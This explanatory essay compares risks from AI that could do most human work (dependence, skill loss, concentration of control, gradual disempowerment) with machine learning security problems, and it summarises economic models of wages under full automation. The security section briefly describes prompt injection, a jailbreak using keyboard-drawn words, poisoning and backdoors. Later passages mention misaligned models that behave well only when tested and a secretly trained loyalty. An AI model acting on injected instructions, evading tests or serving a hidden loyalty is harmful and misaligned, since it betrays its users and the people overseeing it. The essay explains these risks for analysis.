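# Risks from AI that can do most human work, compared with machine learning security problems

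## AI that can do most human work, and what machine learning security covers

Labour-replacing AI is AI that can do most of the work people do for pay, at a similar or lower cost. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). No such system exists yet. If one did, it could do harm even if nobody attacked it and nothing in it broke. People might depend on it, lose the skills it replaced, and have little power to oppose whoever owns or directs it.

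Computer scientists already study a different kind of AI danger, called machine learning security problems. These are weaknesses that let an attacker make an AI system misbehave, reveal data or stop working. Engineers know roughly how to deal with them, by finding the weakness, fixing it and testing again. Judging whether this routine would also help against dependence or lost skill requires knowing whether those risks are of the same kind and how they build up over decades. The evidence is indirect, because it has to come from argument, economic models, history, expert opinion and studies of people who use today's weaker systems.

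### What counts as doing most human work

The best-known definition of AGI is from OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It compares AI with humans on performance but not on cost, and it leaves open whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages.

Economists tend to ask what an economy could produce with computers alone. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, treats every kind of valuable work as something that either people or compute can supply, compute being the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems. For each kind of work ω, the amount done is

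X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω)

Here L is human labour, Q is the compute the economy uses for the task, and α is the number of units of compute needed to reproduce one unit of human work. If α is infinite, no amount of compute can do the task. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, says an economy has developed AGI once α is finite for all work, including physical work done by computer-controlled machinery.

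His definition is wider than OpenAI's, because it covers all work. It is also more lenient, because the machine only has to match a person and may use any finite amount of compute. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) uses a simpler model, in which machines substitute perfectly for workers. Its formula for national output is Y = A·F(K, L + M), where A stands for technology, K for capital, L for labour and M for computers and robots. Because L and M are added together, a unit of one can replace a unit of the other without reducing output.

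Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply to Restrepo in *Discussion*, where they doubt that "all work" is the right test for AGI. People value sport because humans struggle and win, so it is hard to say how much compute would do an athlete's job. Restrepo partially answers this with an imagined AI therapist that never tires and knows its patient perfectly. He suggests that enough compute could make up for a missing "human touch", in which case α would be very high but still finite. That seems more plausible for therapy than for sport. Thompson and colleagues prefer a looser definition, under which AGI exists once machines can do some set of tasks that is enough, on its own, for output to grow without limit, even if athletes could keep their jobs.

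A definition that covers most human work is enough for studying risk, but it has to include cost. A machine that did a job at a hundred times the going wage would change few people's lives.

### "Can do", "is cheaper at" and "has replaced"

Suppose an AI system can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, but the compute costs $40 and the bookkeeper earns $25 an hour. No sensible employer would use the AI. If the compute cost falls to $15, the AI looks cheaper, but having an accountant spend twenty minutes checking the results, at $45 an hour, adds another $15. The total is then $30, so the bookkeeper still costs less.

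*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) focuses on that second cost, arguing that human verification, rather than automation, is the bottleneck to growth. Firms might skip the checking, but the paper treats that as a hidden cost to the whole economy, since unverified output can look valuable when it isn't.

Physical work may widen the gap further. Perception and movement come easily to people but often take enormous amounts of computation, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this pattern to Restrepo's equations and finds that people could keep doing essential physical tasks for a long time, or indefinitely if compute stops growing or α for those tasks is infinite. The economy would meet Restrepo's definition of AGI if α were high but finite, even though plumbers would still have work, but not if α were infinite.

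Restrepo calls work "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and his candidates include hospitality, design, customer support and academic economics. People may keep doing some supplementary work because the compute needed to automate it would be more useful elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo proves only that some supplementary work may be left to people.

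It is uncertain how long human labour will remain cheaper than AI for work that AI can do. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which estimated that, in many jobs computer vision could already do, human labour would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Better algorithms could shorten that period. According to another figure they cite, algorithmic improvements between 2014 and 2023 did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. However, that figure covers only training, not the cost of fitting a system into a workplace and checking what it does.

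Even if a machine can do a job for less money, it doesn't replace workers until employers reorganise around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives a sense of this lag (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It cites an estimate that AI could technically do or assist with tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies, but reported use in the United States ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and overall employment, although others found fewer jobs for early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. All of this evidence dates from before December 2025.

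As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People still do most paid work.

### Attacks on AI systems

Machine learning security has a large literature and a fairly settled vocabulary, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They sort attacks largely by what the attacker wants to break: the integrity of a system's outputs, the privacy of the information it holds, or its availability to other users. For systems that generate text or images, they add misuse, where an attacker gets around developers' limits on a model.

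Most of the famous cases are attacks on integrity. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, so that the system misreads it. For example, researchers put black and white stickers on stop signs so that a vision system classified them as speed limit signs, though drivers could still recognize them. Poisoning happens during training. A spammer who can add messages to a filter's training data may train it to let his later mail through. In a "backdoor" attack, which is a form of poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data, and the model behaves normally until that pattern appears in an input.

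Prompt injection works on language models because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text. For example, someone hides a line in a web page that tells any AI assistant to forward its user's email. When the user asks for a summary of the page, the assistant also sends the email. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never interacts with the assistant directly. Users can also attack directly. In one case, a chatbot refused a request that contained a forbidden word but answered when the user drew the word with keyboard characters.

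Many privacy attacks need only ordinary access to the model. If a hospital trains a model on patient records, an outsider may be able to question it until it reproduces part of a record. Just learning that a person's record was in the training set can reveal their diagnosis, for example if every patient in the set had cancer. Model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, targets the model itself. A competitor can send many queries to a paid service and use the answers to work out how the model behaves or to build a copy.

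Denial-of-service attacks target availability. An attacker can flood a machine learning service with requests, as with any website. Machine learning also allows a subtler "energy-latency" attack, in which the attacker delays other users by sending inputs that take the model unusually long to process.

All six cases involve an attacker, and NIST's scheme depends on there being one. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They explicitly exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. In each case, an owner or user also wanted to protect something, and there is a fairly clear test of whether the protection failed, such as whether the system still read the stop sign correctly. ID.me, a company that checks identities by face recognition, could count more than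 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. Some breaches are hard to notice, and a backdoor may sit unused for years, but once the facts are known, there is little dispute about whether the protection failed.

Fixing a weakness in a machine learning model is less certain than fixing one in other parts of computer security. Developers can train a model on adversarial examples with the correct labels, which makes it harder to fool but usually less accurate on normal inputs. They can also test its predictions under random noise, or verify its behaviour mathematically, which takes a lot of computation. Many proposed defences have failed. One team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and another bypassed thirteen defences. Machine learning has no equivalent of the formal proofs that support much of cryptography. Still, an operator who finds a weakness can retrain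 the model, filter its inputs or take it offline, then repeat the attack to see whether it still works.

### Dependence, skill loss and concentration of control

Dependence on AI means that people could no longer carry on an activity acceptably if the AI were withdrawn. For example, a small accountancy firm might hand its tax returns to an AI system and, over a few years, let go of the staff who used to prepare them. Even if the system works well, the returns will be late if the supplier shuts it down the week before the filing deadline, because nobody left at the firm can prepare them in time. A firm that used the system just as heavily but kept enough staff who could take over would have a difficult month without it, but would not be dependent on it.

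Skill loss is a decline in what people can do without the AI. A driver who has followed a navigation app for ten years may struggle to cross her own city without it, because her unaided performance has dropped. Her son, who learned to drive with the app, never learned to find his way without it. That counts as skill loss too, though no test would show a decline, because he was never better at it.

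Concentration of control means that a few people or organisations direct the systems that do most of the work. If a town's clinic, school and most of its shops ran on assistants from the same two companies, the town would have to accept it when one company doubled its price or changed what its assistant would do. Thompson and colleagues raise a larger concern, that the gap in wealth between the owners of AI systems and everyone else could turn into overwhelming political power.

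These can all begin before AI does most human work. The driver, for example, lost her sense of direction by relying on a program that can do only one thing. Labour-replacing AI would increase the scale, since it could affect nearly every occupation at once and leave fewer unaffected people to fall back on.

### Where the three risks fall in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Misuse means that someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance in fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons. Malfunctions range from made-up facts to "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. Systemic risks come from wide deployment across society and the economy. The glossary traces them to changes in behaviour,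 organisations and social structures "rather than directly from AI capabilities". (The European Union's AI Act uses the same term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, which is a different idea.)

This scheme has no separate category for machine learning security. Security problems involve attacks on the AI itself, whereas misuse involves using the AI to attack something else. The two overlap when someone breaks a model's safeguards to misuse it.

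Skill loss falls under systemic risks, in a section on human autonomy that covers critical thinking, excessive trust in automated advice, and doctors who became worse at finding tumours unaided. The glossary covers dependence under "passive loss of control", in which over-reliance on AI for decisions or other important functions undermines human control. The section on loss of control, under malfunctions, sets this possibility aside to focus on AI systems that actively undermine control. The autonomy section also covers part of dependence.

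The 2026 edition, which narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, has no section on concentration of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) did have one, on market concentration and single points of failure. It put the cost of developing a leading model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars and described a market in which success leads to more success. It also warned that if banks, hospitals and other critical services all rely on a few models, a fault in one model could affect a whole sector, and it found little research on how to predict or prevent such failures. An attacker could also exploit such a fault, so a security problem that would be minor in one hospital becomes serious once every hospital depends on the same model.

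## Arguments that the risks are of a different kind

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for treating these risks separately. It argues that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and government through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI, each sensible for whoever made it. Earlier work on extreme AI risks mostly dealt with deliberate misuse or with AI systems that suddenly seize control. The argument also appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). This position paper supports its view with reasoning, history and economic theory rather than experiments.

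### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how far a system gives people what they want, whether the system is a piece of software or a whole economy. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures are fairly well aligned with what people want, but nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. People keep them aligned in two ways: by deliberate acts such as voting, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
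3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, such as addictive media, and AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying against limits on AI.
6. If all the systems drift in the same direction, people end up disempowered: they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and in the worst case cannot keep themselves alive.

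The first claim is easy to doubt. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the framework assumes institutions healthy enough for people to correct what goes wrong, so the later steps need to be reconsidered if today's institutions are worse than that. Kulveit and colleagues concede that markets have supported human trafficking and that governments have committed genocide. But even the worst governments needed people to grow food and fight, and tended to collapse if they could not meet basic needs. The argument can therefore rest on a weaker premise, that the need for human labour limits how badly institutions can treat people.

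### Explicit and implicit influence

People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. They also have implicit influence because they are needed. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of buying a coffee. The farmers, drivers and baristas who supply it have never thought about the customer. They serve her because she can pay, and she can pay mainly because somebody needs her work.

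Governments depend on people in a similar way. A state that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has reason to educate them and avoid provoking them, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture has depended on people too, since even a harmful ideology could last only if enough of its followers survived to pass it on.

AI could weaken explicit influence without changing any law. If a hospital had machines that could do its nurses' jobs, a strike would put little pressure on it, even though the nurses still had the legal right to strike. Anyone who checked only whether people still had their rights would miss the change.

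Kulveit and colleagues say people overlook implicit influence because they have never seen a society without it. That is plausible, but it also makes their theory hard to check. No country has ever run without human labour, so nobody can observe how the government of such a country would behave.

### From lower wages to less responsive governments

In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and household spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product. People mostly produce things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could stop being true if AI did most human work.

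The harm might begin when a logistics company replaces its planners with an AI system that works through the night and costs less. Rival companies then have to do the same or lose customers. Once this happens in most occupations, wages fall, though economic models disagree about when and how far. Some of the damage may come early. If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they have less reason to pay for years of training in it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people increases the need for AI.

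If AI does most human work, households have less to spend unless they own shares or receive public payments. More of the money belongs to the owners of AI systems, or is spent by AI systems that make purchases themselves, so businesses shift towards serving these buyers. For example, a builder may earn more from data centres than from flats.

If AI did most human work, the government would collect less tax from wages and more from the profits of AI. It would then resemble what political scientists call a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Such states depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. A government funded by AI would lose little money if its people were badly educated or unhappy. If AI also did much of the policing and administration, there would be fewer officials and soldiers who could refuse an order.

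Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would shift the burden onto the state. Citizens would need payments from a government that no longer relied on them, so their safety would depend on its continuing goodwill.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn that evidence for one step in such a pathway does not establish the others. They add that delegating work to AI does not disempower people who can still make the decisions, find a replacement and reverse the arrangement. The step from tax revenue to unresponsive government seems especially uncertain. Oil states still employ human officials and soldiers, so a state that ran on AI might treat its citizens worse than oil states do. But a country with long-established elections and courts might keep them after the economic reasons for them had gone.

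### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment is relative when people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and services, and households decide how to use 80 of them. Decades later, it produces 2,000 units and households control 160. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 80% to 8%. The rest of the output might go to computing centres whose purposes nobody chose and few people understand.

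People might not object, partly because official statistics would show a boom. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural situation to that of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

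Disempowerment is absolute if people cannot meet their basic needs. This could happen even in a rich economy if AI businesses outbid households for land, energy and raw materials. Food and heating would become expensive, even while films and software cost almost nothing. Companies might also stop maintaining supply chains that serve only people, because other customers would pay more.

Absolute disempowerment would be a disaster, but whether relative disempowerment is harmful is more open to dispute. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct its own future. Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that handing decisions to AI that truly served their interests could be a good outcome. They disagree partly about values, since someone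 could accept every forecast Kulveit and colleagues make and still not mind if a wiser decision-maker took over.

### Four questions that separate the risks

Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor NIST's classification of attacks offers a way to compare these risks with security problems. The two differ mainly in whether the harm needs an attacker, whether it needs a malfunction (the system doing something its owner or user did not want), and whether testing the system alone could reveal the danger. They also differ in whether the danger would shrink or grow if the system became more reliable and did what its owner wanted more often.

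The comparison includes misaligned AI, which means AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| Risk | Needs an attacker? | Needs a malfunction? | Could testing the system alone reveal it? | Effect of greater reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes, which the attacker causes | Often | Smaller |
| Data leak | Usually | Yes | Often | Smaller |
| Misaligned AI | No | Yes | Sometimes | Smaller |
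| Dependence | No | No | No | Usually larger |
| Skill loss | No | No | No | Usually larger |
| Concentration of control | No | No | No | Larger if few companies can supply the system |

A data leak usually involves an attacker, but a model could also reveal a patient's record to someone who asked an innocent question. Misaligned AI falls between the two groups because it needs no attacker, but engineers can look for it in the system and would count it as a fault. They might not find it, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

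The two kinds of risk differ most sharply in reliability. Suppose the accountancy firm's AI system for preparing tax returns fails one day a month. The firm keeps two people who can do the work by hand, and each failure costs $1,000 in overtime, or $12,000 a year. A better system fails only once in five years, so the firm lets the two people go. When it does fail, the firm misses its deadlines and loses $100,000, an average of $20,000 a year. The new system fails one-sixtieth as often, but the expected loss from failures is two-thirds higher.

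The firm may still benefit overall, because it saves two salaries. Its managers have not made a mistake, and engineers would find nothing to repair. The larger danger is that thousands of firms make the same choice, use the same supplier, and all lose the service on the same day.

Skill loss follows a similar pattern. People keep practising if they have to correct a system's errors, and practise less as the errors become rare. An AI tutor that made its students do the work could have the opposite effect, which is why the table includes the word "usually". Concentration of control depends largely on competition. If dozens of companies could offer equally reliable systems, customers could switch providers.

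Researchers can still test for dependence and skill loss, as long as the test includes people. A hospital can switch off an AI system for a day, under supervision, and see how well its doctors manage. Testing a whole society is harder. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws as a sign of whether people can still follow them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes long-term studies of the same institutions, because small losses of control might otherwise go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority. Researchers would also need to agree on how much delegation is too much, and nobody has established such a threshold.

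### Where the line blurs

An outage can be both a machine learning security problem and a risk from AI that can do most human work. An attack that takes an AI provider offline is a failure of availability, and the harm depends on how much the provider's customers rely on it. Better security would make the attack less likely, but once it had happened, only people or systems that could take over the work would reduce the damage.

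A hidden loyalty is harder to classify. Suppose an executive at an AI company secretly trains a model to favour the executive's interests whenever it advises a government. This is technically a kind of backdoor, but the attacker already has legitimate access to the model, and the result is concentration of control, possibly even a coup. Security tests might uncover the loyalty, but they would not stop an owner from using a dominant position openly and legally.

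The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh combines the two kinds of risk in a single account. According to Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, Kasirzadeh contrasts sudden, "decisive" catastrophes with an accumulation of less severe harms. Kasirzadeh's "Perfect Storm MISTER" scenario includes manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic upheaval, and violations of rights. These wear society down until some event sets off an irreversible collapse. On this view, a cyberattack that a healthy society would survive might be disastrous for one already weakened by mass unemployment and distrust. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, argue that people can lose influence without any crisis.

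These mixed cases show that an organisation cannot always assign a risk solely to its security team or its economists. The two kinds of risk still differ, because the security fix and the social remedy address separate parts of the harm.

### Does it come down to misalignment or concentrated power?

Davidson, in notes he describes as rough, doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate risk. He thinks its most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. If wages disappeared, the income would go to the owners of capital, who are human and could have AI systems invest it for them. Governments could also tax anything that AI systems earned for themselves. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite AI being aligned is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

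Kulveit and colleagues partly answer the question of whether ownership would protect people. They point to an argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting with most of the advantages. Property is also valuable only to the extent that a government will protect it. Someone who loses her savings today can still earn a wage, but someone who lived entirely on dividends would have no other income.

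Davidson also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control, given that they could ask truthful AI systems for a warning and then coordinate. One possible reply is that leaders have less control over large organisations than they formally hold. An AI system that faithfully served a government department might follow the department's interests over the minister's. Davidson's point is still strong, because a small group with a great deal to lose should find it easier to act together than the general public would.

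AI could also fall somewhere between perfect alignment and seeking power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, considers teams of people and AI whose work reflects human values less well than people's own work would. If these teams are cheaper or more capable, they may win business anyway, and important work will gradually move away from what people care about. Davidson finds this scenario distinctive and worth some thought, but suspects it would be unstable, because moderately aligned AI systems could help researchers align their successors.

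Most people would be little better off if 99% of humanity lost power rather than all of it. Davidson accepts that competition and market forces could leave a small elite in charge without anyone setting out to seize power. His objection therefore changes who would lose power, but concentration of control remains a risk even without an attacker or a malfunction.

### Conflict and resistance

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include only reactions that make matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe with little opposition. Jedlička argues that real societies interpret what is happening to them and fight over it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the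 use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and people who have lost their jobs or independence to it. He also expects the effects to differ between countries, since the European Union's welfare systems and labour protections might soften the shock, and China's government could control how companies deploy AI. He thinks disempowerment is unlikely to be as uniform as the phrase "global and permanent" in Kulveit and colleagues' paper suggests.

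The charge is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts to push back, such as regulation, redistribution and protest, but mostly to explain why they might fail. They expect unions to lose leverage when employers can use AI instead of workers, and advanced surveillance to stop unrest before it grows. They also argue that countries that held back on AI could fall behind, so the strongest economies would be those whose citizens have the least power.

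The historical cases are weaker evidence than they first appear. By Jedlička's own account, the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. The screenwriters could strike because studios still needed scripts from them. AI that replaces labour would remove that leverage. Resistance seems most likely to work early, while employers and governments still need people. Jedlička also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed uprising could strengthen whoever was already in charge.

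### AI as a "normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, with people and organisations still in control. Controlling AI would become a growing part of most people's jobs. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and stress that they expect profound effects even though they call it "normal".

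They think change will be slow because, even once a model is capable, companies have to build products around it, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of keeping it. Almost a year after OpenAI updated ChatGPT to include models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are now old, and they are better evidence of a slow start than of how long the rest will take.

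Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about gradual change, so slow adoption would not refute it. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice a problem and respond, but it could also make the problem harder to see if each year looked much like the one before.

The deeper disagreement is over whether people can keep control of AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can place external limits on what these systems are able to do, even if the systems are not perfectly aligned, and that this is not especially hard. For example, malpractice claims, professional codes and medical device regulations discourage doctors from leaving decisions to a chatbot. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode such limits, because a company that insists on close human oversight will lose to one that does not. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in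 Post-AGI governance*, similarly argues that institutions may, without malice, come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it.

Competition can push companies to remove human review in some industries but not in others. If the law requires every hospital to have a doctor approve each treatment, a careful hospital loses nothing to a careless one. In a lightly regulated business, such as online advertising, a company that removes human review can undercut the rest. The strength of this pressure depends heavily on whether rules bind all competitors, including those in other countries.

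Narayanan and Kapoor's later work keeps their main position but gives more weight to what could overturn it. In 2025 they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learned to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs, and argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, described full automation as one direction among several and urged researchers to build more systems that work with people. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expected human and organisational change to set the pace, but called for serious reform of institutions.

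In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the blogger theahura says the remaining dispute is about whether AI can come to do everything that people do, but better. This is slightly too simple, because cost and regulation also affect who does the work, but the two sides do differ on this assumption. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if AI could replace human labour almost everywhere, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will let this happen or that it will happen soon.

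The normal-technology view supports the distinction from security problems on one point. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technology's social effects emerge from how people use it, and that nobody can predict them from the technology alone. AI companions and delusions linked to chatbot use surprised most observers. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, testing a model on its own will miss much of its effect on society, whether or not AI ever replaces most workers.

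### Has electricity already done this?

The comparison with electricity suggests a further objection, that people already live with dependence on this scale. A modern city could not function for long without power, and few of its residents could cook, heat their homes or keep food fresh by older methods. This dependence developed without an attack, and inspecting the generators would not reveal it. A more reliable grid has deepened it, because households see no reason to keep a stove and a supply of coal.

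The four questions have the same answers for dependence on electricity as for dependence on AI. This is good evidence that dependence differs from machine learning security problems, but it also shows that dependence is not new. Societies have accepted it many times in return for large benefits, and have learned to manage it with backup generators, repair crews and public regulation.

But electricity did not make people unnecessary. Power companies still needed engineers, and factories still needed workers, who spent their wages and paid taxes. Kulveit and colleagues make a related point about the calculator, which did the arithmetic while people still decided what to calculate and why. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* observes that work shifted to brain power when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what role brain power would have left if machines replaced it too.

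The objection rebuts the claim that dependence on AI would be unprecedented merely because it was widespread, but not the argument about implicit influence, which concerns what happens when institutions stop depending on people. That argument applies only if AI can take over nearly all the work that gives people bargaining power, including supervising AI.

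## Economic models of wages when machines can do all the work

The argument for gradual disempowerment assumes that institutions would need people less once AI could do their work. This could mean that wages collapse, or that they hold up but become a tiny part of a much larger economy. The second outcome occurs in Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, where total wages end up at least as high as before AI, but the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, falls towards zero.

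### Why machines end up doing all essential work

In the model, better algorithms lower α, the compute needed to reproduce a unit of human work, until it settles at a finite value for every task. The economy's stock of compute, Q, keeps growing without limit. National output is

Y = F(X(1), X(2), …)

where each X is the amount of one kind of work. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output.

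He calls a kind of work a "bottleneck" if output cannot grow forever unless the amount of that work, or its value, also grows forever. Producing energy, moving goods and doing science are likely examples. All other work, such as hospitality, is supplementary.

Suppose only people maintained power stations and machines did everything else. Compute would keep growing, but the number of human engineers would not. Eventually an extra hour of maintenance would be worth so much that some compute would be better used for maintenance than for other work. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck. People may still do bottleneck work alongside machines, but only supplementary work can remain exclusively human.

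### Why output becomes a sum

The derivation is simplest if all work is a bottleneck. Suppose it takes 4 units of compute to reproduce an hour of a bookkeeper's work. When a person does that hour, 4 units become free for another use, so her hour is worth exactly as much to the economy as 4 extra units of compute. Converting everyone's work in this way gives the economy's total resources, measured in compute:

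R = Q + C

Here C is the compute equivalent of the whole workforce, with each person doing the work in which they save the most compute. If R doubles, the economy can do twice as much of every task, and constant returns mean that output doubles too. Output is therefore a fixed multiple of R:

Y = A × (Q + C)

A is the output that one unit of compute produces. After AGI, output is linear in compute and labour, so an extra worker adds the same amount however much compute there is. Before AGI, more machines usually made each worker more valuable, because the machines needed people. Any supplementary work that people still do adds a separate term to the formula, and that term is smaller than the value of the compute that could replace those workers.

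### Wages and the labour share

In a competitive market, a worker earns what she adds to output. If a unit of compute produces $3 of output and the bookkeeper saves 4 units an hour, her wage is $12. An employer who had to pay her $13 would use compute instead, and one who offered $11 would lose her to a rival. In general,

wage = A × α

where α is for the work in which she saves the most compute. People in supplementary jobs that nobody automates earn less than this, since firms would otherwise find it worthwhile to automate them.

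Total wages are A × C and total output is A × (Q + C), so the labour share is C / (Q + C). C is bounded because the model holds the workforce constant and α has settled, but Q grows without limit, so the share tends to zero.

This result applies to the very long run, and the formula does not predict when the labour share would collapse. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computing power of the world's computers. Brains are a poor guide to the computing power needed to replace a worker, however, since software need not imitate a brain to do accounting.

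Restrepo also extends the model to an economy where wages can keep growing because AI does scientific research too. Each unit of compute produces more every year, so the compute that a worker saves becomes more valuable. If compute grew by 20% a year, and new ideas became harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 2 in his notation), his equations imply that wages would grow by about 10% a year and output by about 30%. Workers' share of income would still fall towards zero because output would grow faster than wages.

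### Why total wages could be higher than before

Restrepo's argument that workers gain as a group uses an imaginary "no-AGI zone". Suppose a representative 1% of workers moved there and worked as people did before AI. Because of constant returns, they would produce 1% of the old output, which is what they used to earn. The rest of the economy would lose output equal to their current wages. If those wages were lower than their old ones, the move would raise total output. But the model assumes that competitive markets already maximize output, so this is impossible. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as before.

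The proof covers only total wages, so a radiologist could lose half her income while a gardener's doubled. It also starts from an economy with no compute. Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain if it started from today's partly automated economy. Many people now earn more because they work with computers that can't do the whole job without them, and full automation could remove that advantage. Thompson and colleagues also cite evidence that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job.

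Restrepo also assumes that the supply of each skill is fixed. But people could retreat to a no-AGI zone only if they still knew how to run farms, factories and hospitals without AI. After several decades of skill loss, they might produce much less there than their grandparents did, and the guarantee would be that much weaker.

### Gradual and sudden transitions

How workers fare on the way to full automation depends on what is slowing it. If AI systems can already do every task but compute is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute. When a machine takes over a paralegal's document searches, her pay dips for a while as she and her colleagues move to other tasks. Her pay then recovers until machines become cheap enough to take over the next task, and total wages rise throughout.

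If compute is plentiful but the algorithms don't exist yet, firms automate each task as soon as somebody works out how. Suppose a legal translator earns $60 an hour because no machine can do her job, but the compute needed to do it would cost only $12 an hour. When a capable model appears, her wage immediately drops to $12. Workers whose tasks machines cannot do yet may earn large, temporary premiums. Total wages can also drop suddenly if the new technology is only slightly more productive than the people it replaces.

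Restrepo concludes that governments should help workers share the risks of a sudden transition. Thompson and colleagues expect limited compute to delay the automation of some tasks and missing algorithms to delay others.

### A falling share with steady wages

In a hypothetical example, labour earns 60 units of income and compute earns 40. If labour income stays fixed while compute income doubles every three years, labour's share of total income falls from 60% to about 43% after three years and 27% after six.

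| Year | Labour income | Compute income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| 6 | 60 | 160 | 27% |
| 9 | 60 | 320 | 16% |
| 12 | 60 | 640 | 9% |
| 15 | 60 | 1,280 | 4.5% |

After 15 years the labour share is 60 / (60 + 1,280), or about 4.5%. If prices, the number of workers and the division of wages among them have not changed, no worker is poorer.

Workers have lost most of their bargaining power, though. If half of them went on strike in year 15, and output is a simple sum, as in Restrepo's model, the economy would lose 30 units out of 1,340, or about 2%. Growth in compute would make up for that loss in about five weeks. In an economy that still needed people for essential work, the same strike could stop nearly all production. Restrepo writes, "Today, if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse." His title refers to a future in which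 that is no longer true.

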